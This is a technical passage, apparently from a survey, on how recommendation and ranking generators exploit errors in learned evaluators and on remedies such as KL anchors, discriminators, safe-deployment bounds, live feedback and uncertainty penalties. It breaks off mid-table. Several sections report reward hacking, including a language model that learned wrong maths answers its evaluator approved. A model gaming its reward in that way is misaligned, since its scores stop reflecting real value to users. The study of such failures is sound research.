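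Huzhang and colleagues hold the generator near the log in EG-Rerank+ by adding a discriminator, a third network that learns to tell the generator's lists from logged ones. It processes a list from top to bottom, as the AliExpress evaluator does, and gives each item a number, *score*ᵢ. A high number means that the item, given those above it, looks like part of a logged list. The generator's reward for placing item *i* is then

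*R*⁺ᵢ = *p*ᵢ + β × *score*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the evaluator's predicted chance of a purchase and β sets how much resemblance to the log counts. Suppose β is 0.01. A ninth expensive kettle with a predicted chance of 0.030 and a discriminator score of −2 earns 0.010, while a mug with a predicted chance of 0.020 and a score of 0.5 earns 0.025. The generator learns to place the mug, although the evaluator prefers the kettle.

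The discriminator and the generator train together, so the discriminator always learns from the generator's latest lists. The training formula in the paper swaps the real and generated lists, which would reward the opposite behaviour, so an implementation should follow the paper's written description instead.

This reward is closely related to a KL penalty. Let μ be the distribution of logged lists and π the distribution of the generator's lists. In the usual form of such training, a perfect discriminator's total for a list is log(μ(*x*)/π(*x*)). This total averages −KL(π ‖ μ) over the generator's own lists, so the generator maximises the evaluator's score minus β times π's KL divergence from μ. The discriminator needs only examples of logged lists, whereas an explicit KL penalty would need the probability that the old system showed each list, which a system with many stages often cannot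 provide.

The effect in the AliExpress simulation was tiny. The true value rose from 6.962 purchases per list with EG-Rerank to 6.973 with EG-Rerank+, while the evaluator's score rose from 7.365 to 7.368. The evaluator's overestimate fell only from 0.403 to 0.396. Each method's true value varied by about 0.01 between its ten runs, so the gain of 0.011 is roughly two standard errors.

The simulation was a poor test of the idea, however. Its training lists were uniformly random, so the discriminator could only pull the generator towards random-looking pages. On the live site, where the logged lists came from a mature ranking system, EG-Rerank+ raised the conversion rate by 0.63% over EG-Rerank. This result is more encouraging but uncertain, and a conversion rate does not show whether the evaluator's overestimate shrank.

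### Penalising distance from the starting policy

A KL penalty for moving away from the starting generator needs no discriminator, because it compares the policy's current probabilities with those of a saved copy of the generator. It limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction.

The starting generator shows the three kettle pages, Lists A, B and C, for 70%, 29% and 1% of requests. Moving 20 percentage points from List A to List B produces a divergence of 0.089 nats. Moving 6.5 points from List A to List C, the page of nearly identical expensive kettles, produces the same divergence. The first change raises the true value by 0.40 purchases per 100 showings, and the second lowers it by 0.26. The penalty gives some protection because it increases more for each point moved to a rare list. But a list may be rare because it is bad or because the old system missed it, and the penalty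 is the same in both cases.

Li and colleagues tested a stronger penalty in the item-level experiments where recommendations collapsed onto fewer products. They raised the KL coefficient, which multiplies the divergence in the training objective, from 0.001 to 0.01. The table shows how many different products the model ranked first across all test shoppers.

| Data and naming scheme | Before reinforcement learning | After, coefficient 0.001 | After, coefficient 0.01 |
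|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, code sequences | 1,317 | 837 | 847 |
| Sports, code sequences | 840 | 169 | 192 |
| Beauty, single tokens | 857 | 544 | 543 |
| Sports, single tokens | 463 | 168 | 169 |

The tenfold increase changed the count by at most about 23 products, compared with the 295 to 671 that training had removed. Hit rates hardly changed either.

One likely reason is that even the larger coefficient was too small to matter. GRPO, the training method, normally rescales the rewards within each group so that a typical difference is about 1. At a coefficient of 0.01, moving one nat away from the starting model would add a penalty of only 0.01. The 400 training steps and the learning rate probably limited the model's movement much more than the penalty did, which fits the earlier finding that a lower learning rate preserved more variety. The experiment shows that this increase did not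 help, but it does not rule out every KL penalty.

Even a much larger coefficient might not prevent this kind of collapse, because the divergence is averaged over users and the harm appears only when their recommendations are considered together. Suppose that, for each of 1,000 users, the model gives a 30% probability to a different favourite product and a 28% probability to the same kettle. If training swaps these two probabilities, the kettle becomes the first recommendation for everyone. The number of different products ranked first falls from 1,000 to 1, but the divergence is only 0.0014 nats.

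Removing each product's average score from the reward, as Li and colleagues propose, changed the direction of training and preserved much more variety.

### Imitating the log during training

OneRec, a recommendation system at Kuaishou that uses a single model to generate video recommendations, is trained without a KL penalty. Its developers dropped the penalty because supervised training runs alongside the reinforcement learning and keeps the model stable. In the supervised training, the model learns to reproduce videos that users have recently been shown. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on the system's second version, this training is meant to follow users' changing interests and prevent the model from moving too far from its pre-trained state.

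Imitation minimises −Σ μ(*x*) log π(*x*), which equals KL(μ ‖ π) plus a constant, whereas the usual KL penalty is KL(π ‖ μ). Suppose List A makes up 70% of the log and List B 30%, and a generator shows List A for 35% of requests, List B for 15% and List C for the other half. KL(π ‖ μ) is infinite because the log never contains List C. KL(μ ‖ π) is only 0.69 because the generator still shows both logged lists, just half as often. Imitation is therefore good at keeping a generator from dropping lists that the old system showed, but it only mildly discourages lists that the old system never produced.

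The data that anchors the policy also changes over time. Once OneRec was serving a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, some of the recent videos it learned to imitate were probably its own recommendations. Training on recent data helps the model keep up with new videos and interests, but a flaw in its recommendations can then enter the data meant to restrain it, unless the developers give more weight to videos that users liked.

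### A guarantee for cautious changes

None of these anchors guarantees how well the new policy will perform. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2023), in *Safe Deployment for Counterfactual Learning to Rank with Exposure-Based Risk Minimization*, derive a lower bound on a new policy's expected clicks and train the policy to maximise it. They estimate the clicks by reweighting the logged data, without a learned list evaluator. Their method assumes that the probability of a click is the probability that a user looks at the position, multiplied by the item's own relevance.

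Under this assumption, two policies are similar if they direct users' attention to the same items, even if they never produce the same order. Let *e*(*d*) be item *d*'s share of attention under the new policy and *e*₀(*d*) its share under the old one. Gupta and colleagues call this exposure, and they measure the difference between the policies by

D = Σ *e*(*d*)² / *e*₀(*d*),

averaged over requests. D is 1 if nothing changes and grows as attention moves to items that used to get little. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true expected number of clicks per list is at least

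estimated clicks − √((*Z*/*N*) × ((1 − δ)/δ) × D),

where *N* is the number of logged lists and *Z* is the average number of positions that a user looks at.

The table shows this calculation for three items, with δ = 0.05. A user looks at the first, second and third positions with probability 1, 1/4 and 1/9, following the pattern in the paper's simulation.

| New order | D | Deduction with 10,000 logged lists | Deduction with 1,000,000 |
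|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.00 | 0.051 | 0.0051 |
| Second and third items swapped | 1.18 | 0.055 | 0.0055 |
| First and third items swapped | 6.80 | 0.133 | 0.0133 |

With 10,000 lists, training will swap the lower two items if this raises the estimate by more than about 0.0045 clicks per list, but it will swap the first and third only if the estimate rises by more than 0.082. A hundred times more data makes both thresholds ten times smaller. A divergence between whole lists could not distinguish the two swaps, because neither new order appears in a log that contains only the old one.

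Gupta and colleagues tested the method on three public search datasets with simulated clicks. The old system was a ranker they had trained on 3% of the human relevance labels. With 400 logged interactions on a Microsoft dataset, ordinary reweighting produced an NDCG of 0.389, well below the old system's 0.435, while the cautious method reached 0.434. Across the datasets, the cautious method needed between 125 and 400 interactions to match the old system, 89% to 97% fewer than the 1,100 to 11,000 that ordinary reweighting needed. With a billion interactions, the two methods performed almost identically.

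The proof of the guarantee covers a policy chosen without reference to the logged clicks, but training selects a policy because its estimate from those clicks is high. The optimiser's curse therefore applies, and the true failure rate could exceed δ. The deduction also accounts only for random error, so it shrinks as the log grows, even though a list evaluator's systematic errors may not. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025), which restates the bound, recommends it for cases where clicks are scarce.

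The assumption about clicks matters just as much, because it rules out effects between items. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a page that contains a decoy or nine similar kettles.

### Limits that do not depend on user behaviour

*Practical and Robust Safety Guarantees for Advanced Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2024), a later paper by the same researchers, extends the bound to doubly robust estimates and to users who click on top results simply because they trust the search engine. It also tests what happens when the assumptions fail, by simulating users who mostly click on irrelevant documents, the reverse of what the method expects. As the log grew, the bound-based method became much worse than the old system, even at its strictest setting, because its deduction shrank while the misleading clicks accumulated.

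Proximal ranking policy optimisation (PRPO) limits how much the training objective can gain from moving any one item. Each item has a weight that depends on its position, such as the discount in DCG. PRPO divides the item's new weight by its old one and ignores any further gain once this ratio passes a limit. If the limit is 1.15, moving a promising document from eighth to sixth place counts in full, because it raises the document's DCG weight by only 13%. Moving it to first place more than triples the weight, but training counts only a 15% rise. For documents that seem irrelevant, a matching lower limit caps the gain from moving them down.

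With the reversed clicks and fixed limits, PRPO's worst losses were about 12%, 10% and 20% on the three datasets. When the limits allowed no change, its performance never fell below the old system's after the first 400 or so queries.

PRPO's safety theorem holds for any user behaviour because, for any loss a company is willing to accept, there are limits tight enough to keep the best ranking under PRPO's objective within that loss. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the same limits also prevent improvements. In their ordinary experiments, they widened the limits as data accumulated so that PRPO could eventually learn the best ranking. If the clicks were misleading, widening the limits would eventually remove the protection, so lasting protection comes from keeping them fixed.

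These experiments use item-level relevance estimates and do not test PRPO with a list-level evaluator. A similar limit on how far each item can move could still be useful with a list-level evaluator, because the limit holds even when the evaluator's score is wrong. It would stop a generator from moving eight obscure kettles onto the first page at once, but it would also rule out a much better page that needed eight new products.

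### What staying close costs

Every anchor makes the new system rank somewhat like the old one. Under a KL penalty, two lists with the same score keep the ratio of probabilities they had at the start. If the old system showed a new seller's kettle a tenth as often as an equally good one from an established seller, the trained generator will do the same unless the evaluator gives higher scores to lists with the new seller's kettle. The old system may have done this only because the new seller lacked a sales history.

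The penalty most strongly holds back lists that the starting generator hardly ever produces. Suppose the generator starts out producing one list almost every time and another once in a million times. For the two to become equally common, the rarer list's score must be higher by 13.8τ, where τ is the temperature that sets the penalty's strength. A real but moderate improvement may never raise the score that much.

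In the AliExpress simulation, EG-Rerank's real gain over conventional ranking was much larger than the growth in the overestimate, so the unusual lists were mostly worth having. An anchor strict enough to remove the overestimate might also have removed much of the gain. A platform can avoid this trade-off only by finding out how users respond to the new lists.

### Retraining the evaluator on the new lists

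In the basic procedure, the platform trains a generator, shows its lists to a small share of users, adds their responses to the evaluator's data, retrains the evaluator and then the generator, and repeats the cycle. Huzhang and colleagues mention live exploration as a way to calibrate an evaluator, but chose the discriminator because it poses no risk to customers and works entirely offline.

In the kettle shop example, the first generator, trained with the strong KL penalty, shows List C for 8% of requests. In a trial with 10,000 showings, List C appears about 800 times and leads to around 48 purchases. These responses are enough to estimate List C's purchase rate at about 6 per 100 showings, give or take 1, instead of the 15 that the evaluator predicted. The shop loses about 32 sales compared with showing List A those 800 times. The shop then trains the generator for a second round, with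 the same penalty measured from the first round's policy.

| | List A | List B | List C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting generator | 70% | 29% | 1% | 10.5 |
| After the first round | 43% | 49% | 8% | 10.7 |
| After a second round with the old evaluator | 16% | 50% | 34% | 9.6 |
| After a second round with the retrained evaluator | 24% | 75% | 1% | 11.5 |

The penalty keeps List C rare enough that trying it does little harm, and the new data from that trial corrects the evaluator before the policy can start showing List C often.

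Real catalogues allow far more than three lists, so the retrained generator may produce another page that the evaluator overrates. Each cycle mainly corrects the evaluator's errors on the pages that the latest generator produces. The number of cycles needed to correct the errors depends on how well the evaluator generalises, for example from an overcrowded page of kettles to one of lamps.

Older data also needs to stay in the training set. If a shop trained only on the previous two weeks of logs, as AliExpress did, and stopped showing List C after its trial, the evidence against List C would be gone from the training data two weeks later. A newly trained evaluator could then overrate the list again.

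### Random traffic and a few reliable answers

A platform can also randomise a small part of its traffic. Small random changes to the new generator's own pages are more useful than completely random pages, few of which resemble anything a good generator would show. Suppose a platform serves ten million pages a day and swaps one random pair of neighbouring items on 1% of them. Each of the nine possible swaps then occurs about 11,000 times a day, so the evaluator can learn the effect of order from comparisons that do not depend on how the old system ranked items. The platform also knows the probability of every change, so it can check later generators by reweighting the log.

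The closest experiment on how much real feedback is enough concerns language models. Rentschler and Roberts, whose model had learned to produce wrong mathematical answers that the evaluator approved, repeated the training while giving the evaluator the correct answers to some of the problems. Accuracy stayed stable through long training when the evaluator had correct answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%.

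Using 1% of real feedback may not be enough to protect a ranking system. The language model's reward was the logarithm of the evaluator's probability that the answer was correct, so a very low probability brought a large penalty. Persuasive phrases that raise this probability from 0.90 to 0.99 add only 0.095 to the reward. If the evaluator has the correct answer and lowers the probability to 0.0001, the reward is −9.2. Even if this happens on only one problem in a hundred, it cancels almost all the benefit of the phrases. By contrast, a shopper who does not buy lowers a ranking system's reward by one purchase at most. The missing purchase is also weak evidence that the page was bad, because most good pages do not lead to a purchase either.

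### Training directly on users' responses

OneRec-V2 replaces the learned reward with rewards based on users' responses, which apply to single videos rather than lists. The first version of OneRec learned from a reward model that combined predictions of several responses, but the developers had only enough computing power to generate and score new recommendations for 1% of users. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* also calls this reward model "susceptible to reward hacking", but gives no measurement of how much hacking occurred.

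The new reward comes from how long the user watched. Longer videos tend to get more watch time whatever their quality, so OneRec-V2 compares each video with others of similar length in the same user's history. If the user watched 17 out of 20 such videos for no longer than this one, it scores 0.85. Videos that score in the top quarter of a training batch receive a reward of +1, videos that the user explicitly disliked receive −1, and the rest are not used in training.

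When OneRec-V2 learns from another system's choices, a disliked video may be one that it would hardly ever recommend itself. An ordinary policy gradient divides the update by the model's current probability for the video, so a probability of 1% makes the update 100 times larger, which can destabilise training. For disliked videos, OneRec-V2 instead divides by at least one minus that probability, 0.99 in this example, which removes the amplification.

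A live experiment compared two sources of responses. One group's model learned only from videos that Kuaishou's older recommendation system had chosen, and the other's also learned from OneRec's own recommendations. Both used about the same number of training samples. On the main Kuaishou app, compared with the first OneRec, the results were:

| Outcome | Older system's videos only | Including OneRec's own videos |
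|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Video views | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Likes | −0.186% | +2.897% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |

Watch time rose less with the model's own videos, but every other outcome in the table improved. Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app, showed the same pattern. This is some of the best evidence that responses to a policy's own output are more useful than the same number of responses to another system's. However, it comes from single videos, and the report gives no margins of error.

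### Reward model, user feedback or both

A second live experiment compared the learned reward with the real responses. All three groups used the new model design, and the figures again show changes from the first OneRec.

| App and outcome | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, time in the app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.283% |
| Kuaishou, watch time | +0.537% | +0.610% | +0.118% |
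| Kuaishou, video views | +0.505% | +0.647% | +0.647% |
| Kuaishou, comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +8.763% |
| Kuaishou Lite, time in the app | +0.163% | +0.213% | +0.207% |
| Kuaishou Lite, watch time | +0.503% | +0.172% | −0.398% |
| Kuaishou Lite, video views | +0.457% | +0.056% | +0.083% |
| Kuaishou Lite, comments | +11.284% | +3.958% | +7.002% |

User feedback did slightly better than the reward model on time in the app, which the developers consider the most important outcome. But the gaps, of 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points on the two apps, are smaller than the differences between two tests of the same method. The user-feedback group used the same settings as the earlier experiment's group that included OneRec's own videos, yet time in the app rose by 0.227% in one and 0.299% in the other on Kuaishou, and by 0.353% and 0.213% on Kuaishou Lite.

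The results also do not show that the reward model failed. Users commented, followed and shared much more with the policy trained on the reward model than with the one trained on user feedback, and on Kuaishou Lite they also watched more. The report attributes this to the reward model combining several goals, while the feedback reward came mainly from watch time. The experiment therefore changed both the target and the source of the reward, so it cannot isolate the effect of removing a learned model's errors.

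With the two methods combined, time in the app was between the results for the separate methods, but watch time on both apps was lower than with either method alone. On Kuaishou Lite, watch time was also lower than with the first OneRec. A company that mixes real feedback into a learned reward has to test the mixture, because methods that work well separately may not work well together.

Using real responses also doesn't fix a flawed scoring rule. Videos of 33 and 60 seconds can fall into the same length group, where watching 40 seconds of the longer one scores higher than finishing the shorter one. A policy could therefore learn to prefer the longest videos in each group even without any error in a learned model.

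### Errors that new feedback leaves in place

Feedback on a policy's own lists corrects the evaluator's overestimates much better than its underestimates. The generator shows lists that the evaluator overrates, so users' responses can be used to correct their scores, but it avoids lists that the evaluator underrates, so there are no responses to correct those. Suppose 30% of viewers would enjoy a new video and the platform shows it to five people. There is a 17% chance that none of them enjoys it. If the system then stops showing the video, it will never collect the data needed to correct its estimate, while an equally good video with a luckier start will keep getting views.

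The OneRec-V2 Technical Report describes signs of such a problem in a test that sent all requests from a separate 1% of traffic to the new model. Compared with the first OneRec, time in the app rose by 0.405% on Kuaishou and 0.958% on Kuaishou Lite, and comments rose by 29% and 17%. Views of cold-start videos, which have little or no viewing history, fell by 44.7% and 36.7%. A measure called cluster density, which the report also treats as a concern, rose by 11.7% and 7.9%. These results show that users can respond well to a system that gives new videos far fewer chances, but not that user feedback caused the decline, because the two systems differed in design as well as reward.

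The loss of views can compound, because new videos with fewer views generate less training data, which makes the next model less likely to recommend them. Their creators may then post less, which changes the catalogue for all users. An A/B test will not reveal this change if both groups draw on the same supply of videos.

Data on users' responses also depend on which videos an older system selected. OneRec-V2 cannot recover the probabilities with which Kuaishou's older pipeline chose its videos, so it trains on them as if the new model had chosen them. The calculation does not correct for videos that the pipeline seldom showed. More data from the same pipeline would repeat the imbalance, and as OneRec takes over more of the traffic, its own imbalance replaces the old one.

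A platform can keep part of its traffic outside this loop by reserving some places for new or rarely shown items, chosen at random from those that meet a minimum standard. If one place in a hundred goes to such items, a feed that shows a billion videos a day will show them ten million times a day. That would be enough to show 100,000 new videos to 100 people each, whatever the current model predicts for them.

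## Changing the reward so that evaluator errors pay less

An anchor discourages the generator from producing good lists as well as bad ones, and collecting new feedback takes time and traffic. A team can also change the reward so that a list gets a lower reward when its score is likely to be wrong. Nobody knows the true value of most lists during training, so every such correction relies on an indirect sign of error.

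### Giving some requests less weight

RewardRank, the method that trains through a blurred sort, uses the evaluator's error on the list that the user saw. For each logged request *i*, Bhatt and colleagues compare the outcome *u*ᵢ (1 for a click, 0 for none) with the evaluator's prediction *û*ᵢ for that list. They then multiply the generator's reward on the request by

*w*ᵢ = 1 − λ |*u*ᵢ − *û*ᵢ|,

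where λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7 and a predicted click chance of 0.9, the request gets a weight of 0.93 if the user clicked and 0.37 if the user did not. Bhatt and colleagues base this on a conjecture that an evaluator that misjudged the logged order is also less reliable on new orders of the same items.

The best setting in their experiments was λ = 0.7. Compared with no correction, it raised the chance of a click in the Baidu simulation from 53.3% to 53.6%, and the simulated shopper's purchase rate from 55.1% to 56.1%. At λ = 0.1 the results were slightly worse than with no correction, and at λ = 1 they were almost the same. Bhatt and colleagues call the improvement slight, and the one-point gain in purchase rate could be due to chance, since those rates have margins of 0.7 to 0.8 points. Improving the evaluator helped at least as much in the Baidu simulation, where adding the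 head that predicts responses to single items raised the click chance from 52.8% to 53.6%.

The effect is small because each request has a single weight, which multiplies the scores of all its possible lists by the same number. The list with the highest score therefore still has the highest score after the correction, even if it is List C, the page of nine expensive kettles. The weights only change which requests matter most when the generator can't fit all of them equally well.

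Chance also affects the weights. In a shop where 5% of pages lead to a purchase, the prediction of a perfect evaluator that predicts 0.05 for every page differs from the outcome by 0.95 whenever somebody buys. With λ = 0.7, the correction would give requests that led to a purchase a weight of 0.34 and all others 0.97, even though the evaluator had made no error.

Bhatt and colleagues tested the conjecture mainly through the final rankings. They also plotted the true and predicted values of the generator's lists, colouring each point by its weight, but did not report how strongly errors on logged orders correlate with errors on new ones. The two could differ, as in the kettle shop, where the evaluator is right about Lists A and B, which fill the log, and wrong only about List C. Measuring its errors on logged pages would not reveal that mistake.

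The simulated shopper judged five random orders for each query, so researchers could test directly, on queries kept out of training, how well the evaluator's error on one order predicts its errors on the other four. They should then repeat the test on orders that the trained generator produces, because training has selected those orders for high scores.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

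Pessimism means scoring a list by a cautious lower estimate of its value where the evaluator is uncertain. The usual form is a lower confidence bound,

*r*ₗₒw(*c*, *x*) = *r*(*c*, *x*) − *k* *s*(*c*, *x*),

where *s* is an estimate of the evaluator's typical error on that list and *k* sets the degree of caution. Unlike a trust weight, this penalty can differ between two lists for the same request, so it can change which one wins.

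A simple way to estimate *s* is to train several evaluators from different random starts, called an ensemble, and measure how much their scores disagree. Sun and colleagues compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores into one reward for a language model: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus half the variance. The table applies these rules to the kettle pages, using invented scores from five evaluators.

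| | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10 |
| List B | 11.5, 11.8, 12.0, 12.2, 12.5 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 12 |
| List C | 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 6 |

The average still picks List C, while both cautious rules pick List B. The cautious scores for List C are still far above its true value, but they are lower than those for List B, which is enough to change the choice.

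The variance rule depends on the units, which here are purchases per 100 showings. If the team counted purchases per showing instead, the averages would shrink by a factor of 100 and the variances by a factor of 10,000, and List C would win again with 0.1496 against 0.12. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation avoids this problem.

A more serious weakness is that evaluators with the same design can share an error. If all five gave List C about 15, no penalty would apply. Sun and colleagues found a similar problem in language models. They trained five reward models on general preference data and measured their disagreement on ordinary chat, mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text. The disagreement was about the same on each, although all but the chat were unlike the training data.

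PURM trains a single model to output a normal distribution for each answer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, instead of one score. The predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is the average of 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂². Narrower distributions improve the fit when the model ranks a training pair correctly, and wider ones improve it when the model ranks the pair wrongly. Training on inconsistent labels therefore makes the model less certain.

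Sun and colleagues do not subtract σ directly. They measure how much an answer's distribution overlaps with each of many others,

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))),

average these overlaps to get an uncertainty *u* between 0 and 1, and use μ − λ*u* as the reward. They then trained a small language model on each kind of reward. Another model judged its answers against those of GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Before training, the small model won 14.6% of these comparisons.

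| Reward | Training step at the peak | Win rate at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 640 | 49.1% |
| Five models, average | 896 | 47.0% |
| Five models, lowest score | 896 | 50.3% |
| Five models, average minus half the variance | 896 | 47.8% |
| PURM, λ = 10 | 960 | 54.7% |

The ensembles delayed the decline but hardly changed the best result, and the plain average delayed it as much as the cautious rules did. PURM delayed the decline and also improved the best result. The benefit depends on choosing the penalty well, because PURM did about as well as the ordinary model with no penalty, and the policy failed to learn a stable strategy with a penalty of λ = 50. These results are for language models scored by an automatic judge, and they have no margins of error.

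The overlap formula may suit ranking less well because an answer with an extreme score overlaps with few others and so receives a small penalty. Suppose λ = 10, every answer has σ = 1, and most have a mean of 0. A typical answer has an uncertainty of 1 and loses 10 points. An answer with a mean of 4 has an uncertainty of 0.14 and loses only 1.4, so its lead grows from 4 points to 12.6. Even if its σ were four times as large, it would lose only 5.4. An isolated, overrated page such as List C could therefore gain from the correction until the generator produced enough similar pages for their distributions to overlap.

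Cost matters too. With five evaluators, the 396 million calls that whole-page policy improvement made on the content feed would become almost two billion.

Some recommendation papers use "uncertainty" to mean the generator's uncertainty about its own output. *Uncertainty-aware Generative Recommendation* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model a reward of 1 for naming the product the user chose next and penalises wrong products in proportion to the probability the model gave them. Two wrong products with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 receive −0.8 and −0.2. This discourages confident mistakes, but it needs a recorded right answer for every example. A generator trained on list-level scores has no such answer for a new list, and it may give its highest probabilities to lists that the evaluator overrates.

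### Does caution favour popular items?

An evaluator is usually most certain about items that users have often seen, so pessimism can favour those items. Suppose a shop has shown one kettle 40,000 times and a new one 400 times, and each sold on 5% of showings. Subtracting two standard errors from each rate leaves 4.8% for the established kettle and 2.8% for the new one. The new kettle would need a recorded rate of about 7.4% to match the established kettle's 4.8% after the same subtraction.

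The effect can also sustain itself, since a kettle that is no longer shown keeps its penalty. This is an example of the Matthew effect, in which an early advantage brings further advantages. The safe ranking method in the previous section has a similar bias.

However, ignoring uncertainty also creates a bias, because it favours unfamiliar lists that the evaluator happens to overrate. In the earlier example, 50 familiar lists were worth 0.30 purchases each and 50 unfamiliar ones were worth 0.25. Subtracting two standard deviations from each score would raise the chance of picking a familiar list from less than 5% to about 94%, and the average true value of the chosen list from about 0.25 to almost 0.30.

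With a penalty of two standard deviations, the unfamiliar lists could still win if they were good. If they were also worth 0.30, one of them would win about 64% of the time, and if they were worth 0.35, more than 99% of the time. The best of 50 scores is inflated by 2.25 standard deviations on average, so the penalty roughly cancels the inflation.

This defence assumes that the evaluator's errors on unfamiliar lists are independent. Fifty pages that all contain the same new kettle share most of their uncertainty, so chance errors give none of them much advantage over the others, yet each receives the full penalty. The objection is therefore strongest for new items and weakest for new arrangements of familiar ones. A designer could penalise only uncertainty about the arrangement, for example by subtracting the average uncertainty of pages that contain the new kettle from that of the page in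 question. Another option is to keep the full penalty and reserve some places for new items.

### Comparing lists only with each other

Another correction is to ignore the absolute level of the scores. *GoalRank*, like Yan and Li, does this by standardising the scores within a group of lists before turning them into target probabilities for the generator. The table shows three lists with true values of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.28.

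| Scores | Target for the first list | Target for the second list | Target for the third list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: 0.30, 0.32, 0.28 | 21% | 72% | 6% |
| All too high by 0.10: 0.40, 0.42, 0.38 | 21% | 72% | 6% |
| Third too high by 0.10: 0.30, 0.32, 0.38 | 8% | 14% | 79% |

An evaluator error shared by all three lists has no effect, but an error of the same size in the third list alone makes the worst list the main target.

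The target formula depends only on the differences between scores, so it protects against shared errors even without subtracting the group's average. Of these two steps, only dividing by the standard deviation changes the targets in these methods. It puts every request on the same scale, so that one with widely spread scores does not dominate training.

Dividing also limits the effect of very large errors. If the evaluator overrated the third list by 10 instead of 0.10, that list's target would rise only from 79% to 81%, the most any list in a group of three can get. The limit is weaker in large groups, where one extreme list out of a hundred can get more than 99% of the target. A large error also shrinks the differences between the other lists' targets. In the correct row, the second list is 3.4 times as likely as the first. An error of 0.10 in the third list cuts this ratio to 1.8, and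 an error of 10 makes the two almost equally likely.

Yan and Li also trained their generator with raw scores instead of standardised ones. On KuaiRand, NDCG fell from 0.8551 to 0.8527, close to the 0.8523 they got by letting the evaluator choose among proposed lists. Standardising therefore accounts for most of the generator's small lead over this approach. But the experiment compares two scales for the same scores and measures success with logged responses, so it does not show that the method withstands evaluator errors.

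Both papers rely instead on the earlier argument that moderate errors do not reverse wide gaps. If no score is wrong by more than *b*, two lists whose scores differ by more than 2*b* must be in the right order. But the condition in *GoalRank* concerns only the largest gap in the group. Even when that gap is wide enough, it guarantees only the order of the highest- and lowest-scored lists. A team would also need to know *b*, and the largest errors probably occur on lists it has never tested.

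In the item-level experiments, GRPO standardised rewards within each group, but this did not prevent exposure collapse. Li and colleagues tried two alternatives, and neither did much better. On the sports data with code sequences, 169 different products were ranked first after training with GRPO, compared with 155 for a variant that did not divide by the group's standard deviation and 205 for a version that standardised each user's scores over the whole catalogue and capped them at three standard deviations.

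### Ranks and capped margins

*MetaStrategy*, in which a large language model writes the settings for one of several competing generators, uses a reward with an upper limit. The evaluator scores all the *N* competing lists together, and the reward is a weighted sum of three parts:

- selection, which is 1 if the model's list has the highest score and 0 otherwise;
- rank, which is (*N* − 1 − *k*) / (*N* − 1), where *k* is the number of lists that score higher;
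- lift, which is the percentage by which the list outscores a standard production generator, capped at a fixed limit in both directions.

The training system replays old requests through the live ranking software, where the evaluator and the user data can change from day to day, so the same list may score differently on Monday and Tuesday. Comparing scores within one call also avoids this problem, because all the lists in a call are scored with the same evaluator and user data.

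Suppose the model's list is the third one above, the standard generator produced the first, and lift is capped at 20%. With correct scores, the model's list gets 0 for selection, 0 for rank and −7% for lift. If the evaluator overrates it by 0.10, it gets 1, 1 and the full 20%. Overrating it by 10 would add nothing more because of the cap, but an error just large enough to make the list win still gives it full credit for selection and rank.

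The reward did not stop the model from repeating itself. One part of its output rates the importance of clicks, product-page views, conversion and sales value, each on a five-point scale, which allows 625 combinations. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model with 4 billion parameters chose its most frequent combination for 76.8% of requests, and one with 0.8 billion did so for 59.9%. *MetaStrategy* warns that such behaviour can exploit regularities in the evaluator. The most frequent combination could also be good for most users, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

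Its developers responded by freezing the model's most frequent strategies after each round of training and entering them as new competitors. For the larger model, the share of the favourite combination fell to 41.2%, while the share of requests for which the evaluator selected the model's list rose from 7.9% to 11.3%. If the evaluator overrates lists built with one of these strategies, it now overrates a competitor's list too, so the strategy no longer gives the model an advantage. The model can still gain by finding a strategy that the evaluator overrates even more.

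The final system used a smaller model that had learned from two larger ones. In a week-long live test, it raised clicks by 2.11% and sales value by 2.83%, with no significant change in the number of transactions. This is good evidence for the system as a whole, but the main experiments compare training methods rather than the parts of the reward, so they do not show how much the ranks and the cap contributed.

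### Subtracting each item's average score

Li and colleagues attack a more specific error, the advantage of items that score highly for everyone. Before training, they take a random sample of 4,000 user histories and calculate each product's average score *m̂*(*i*) and standard deviation σ̂(*i*) across them. Per-item centering replaces the score *r*(*u*, *i*) with

*r*(*u*, *i*) − *m̂*(*i*),

and per-item standardisation divides this difference by σ̂(*i*), or by a minimum value if σ̂(*i*) is very small.

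In the earlier example, a kettle scored 8 with tea drinkers and 6 with coffee drinkers, while a coffee grinder scored 3 and 7. After centering, the kettle scores +1 and −1 and the grinder −2 and +2. Recommending the kettle to everyone then gives an average reward of 0, the same as choosing at random, while recommending the kettle to tea drinkers and the grinder to coffee drinkers gives 1.5. The generator can no longer improve its reward without telling users apart. Standardisation then rescales the grinder's scores to −1 and +1, so they are no longer larger than the kettle's just because they vary more.

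The table compares both corrections with a popularity penalty, which subtracts up to 3 points from a product's score according to how popular it was in the training data. Each cell gives the number of different products the model ranked first, then the hit rate.

| Data and naming scheme | Before reinforcement learning | Uncorrected reward | Popularity penalty | Centering | Standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
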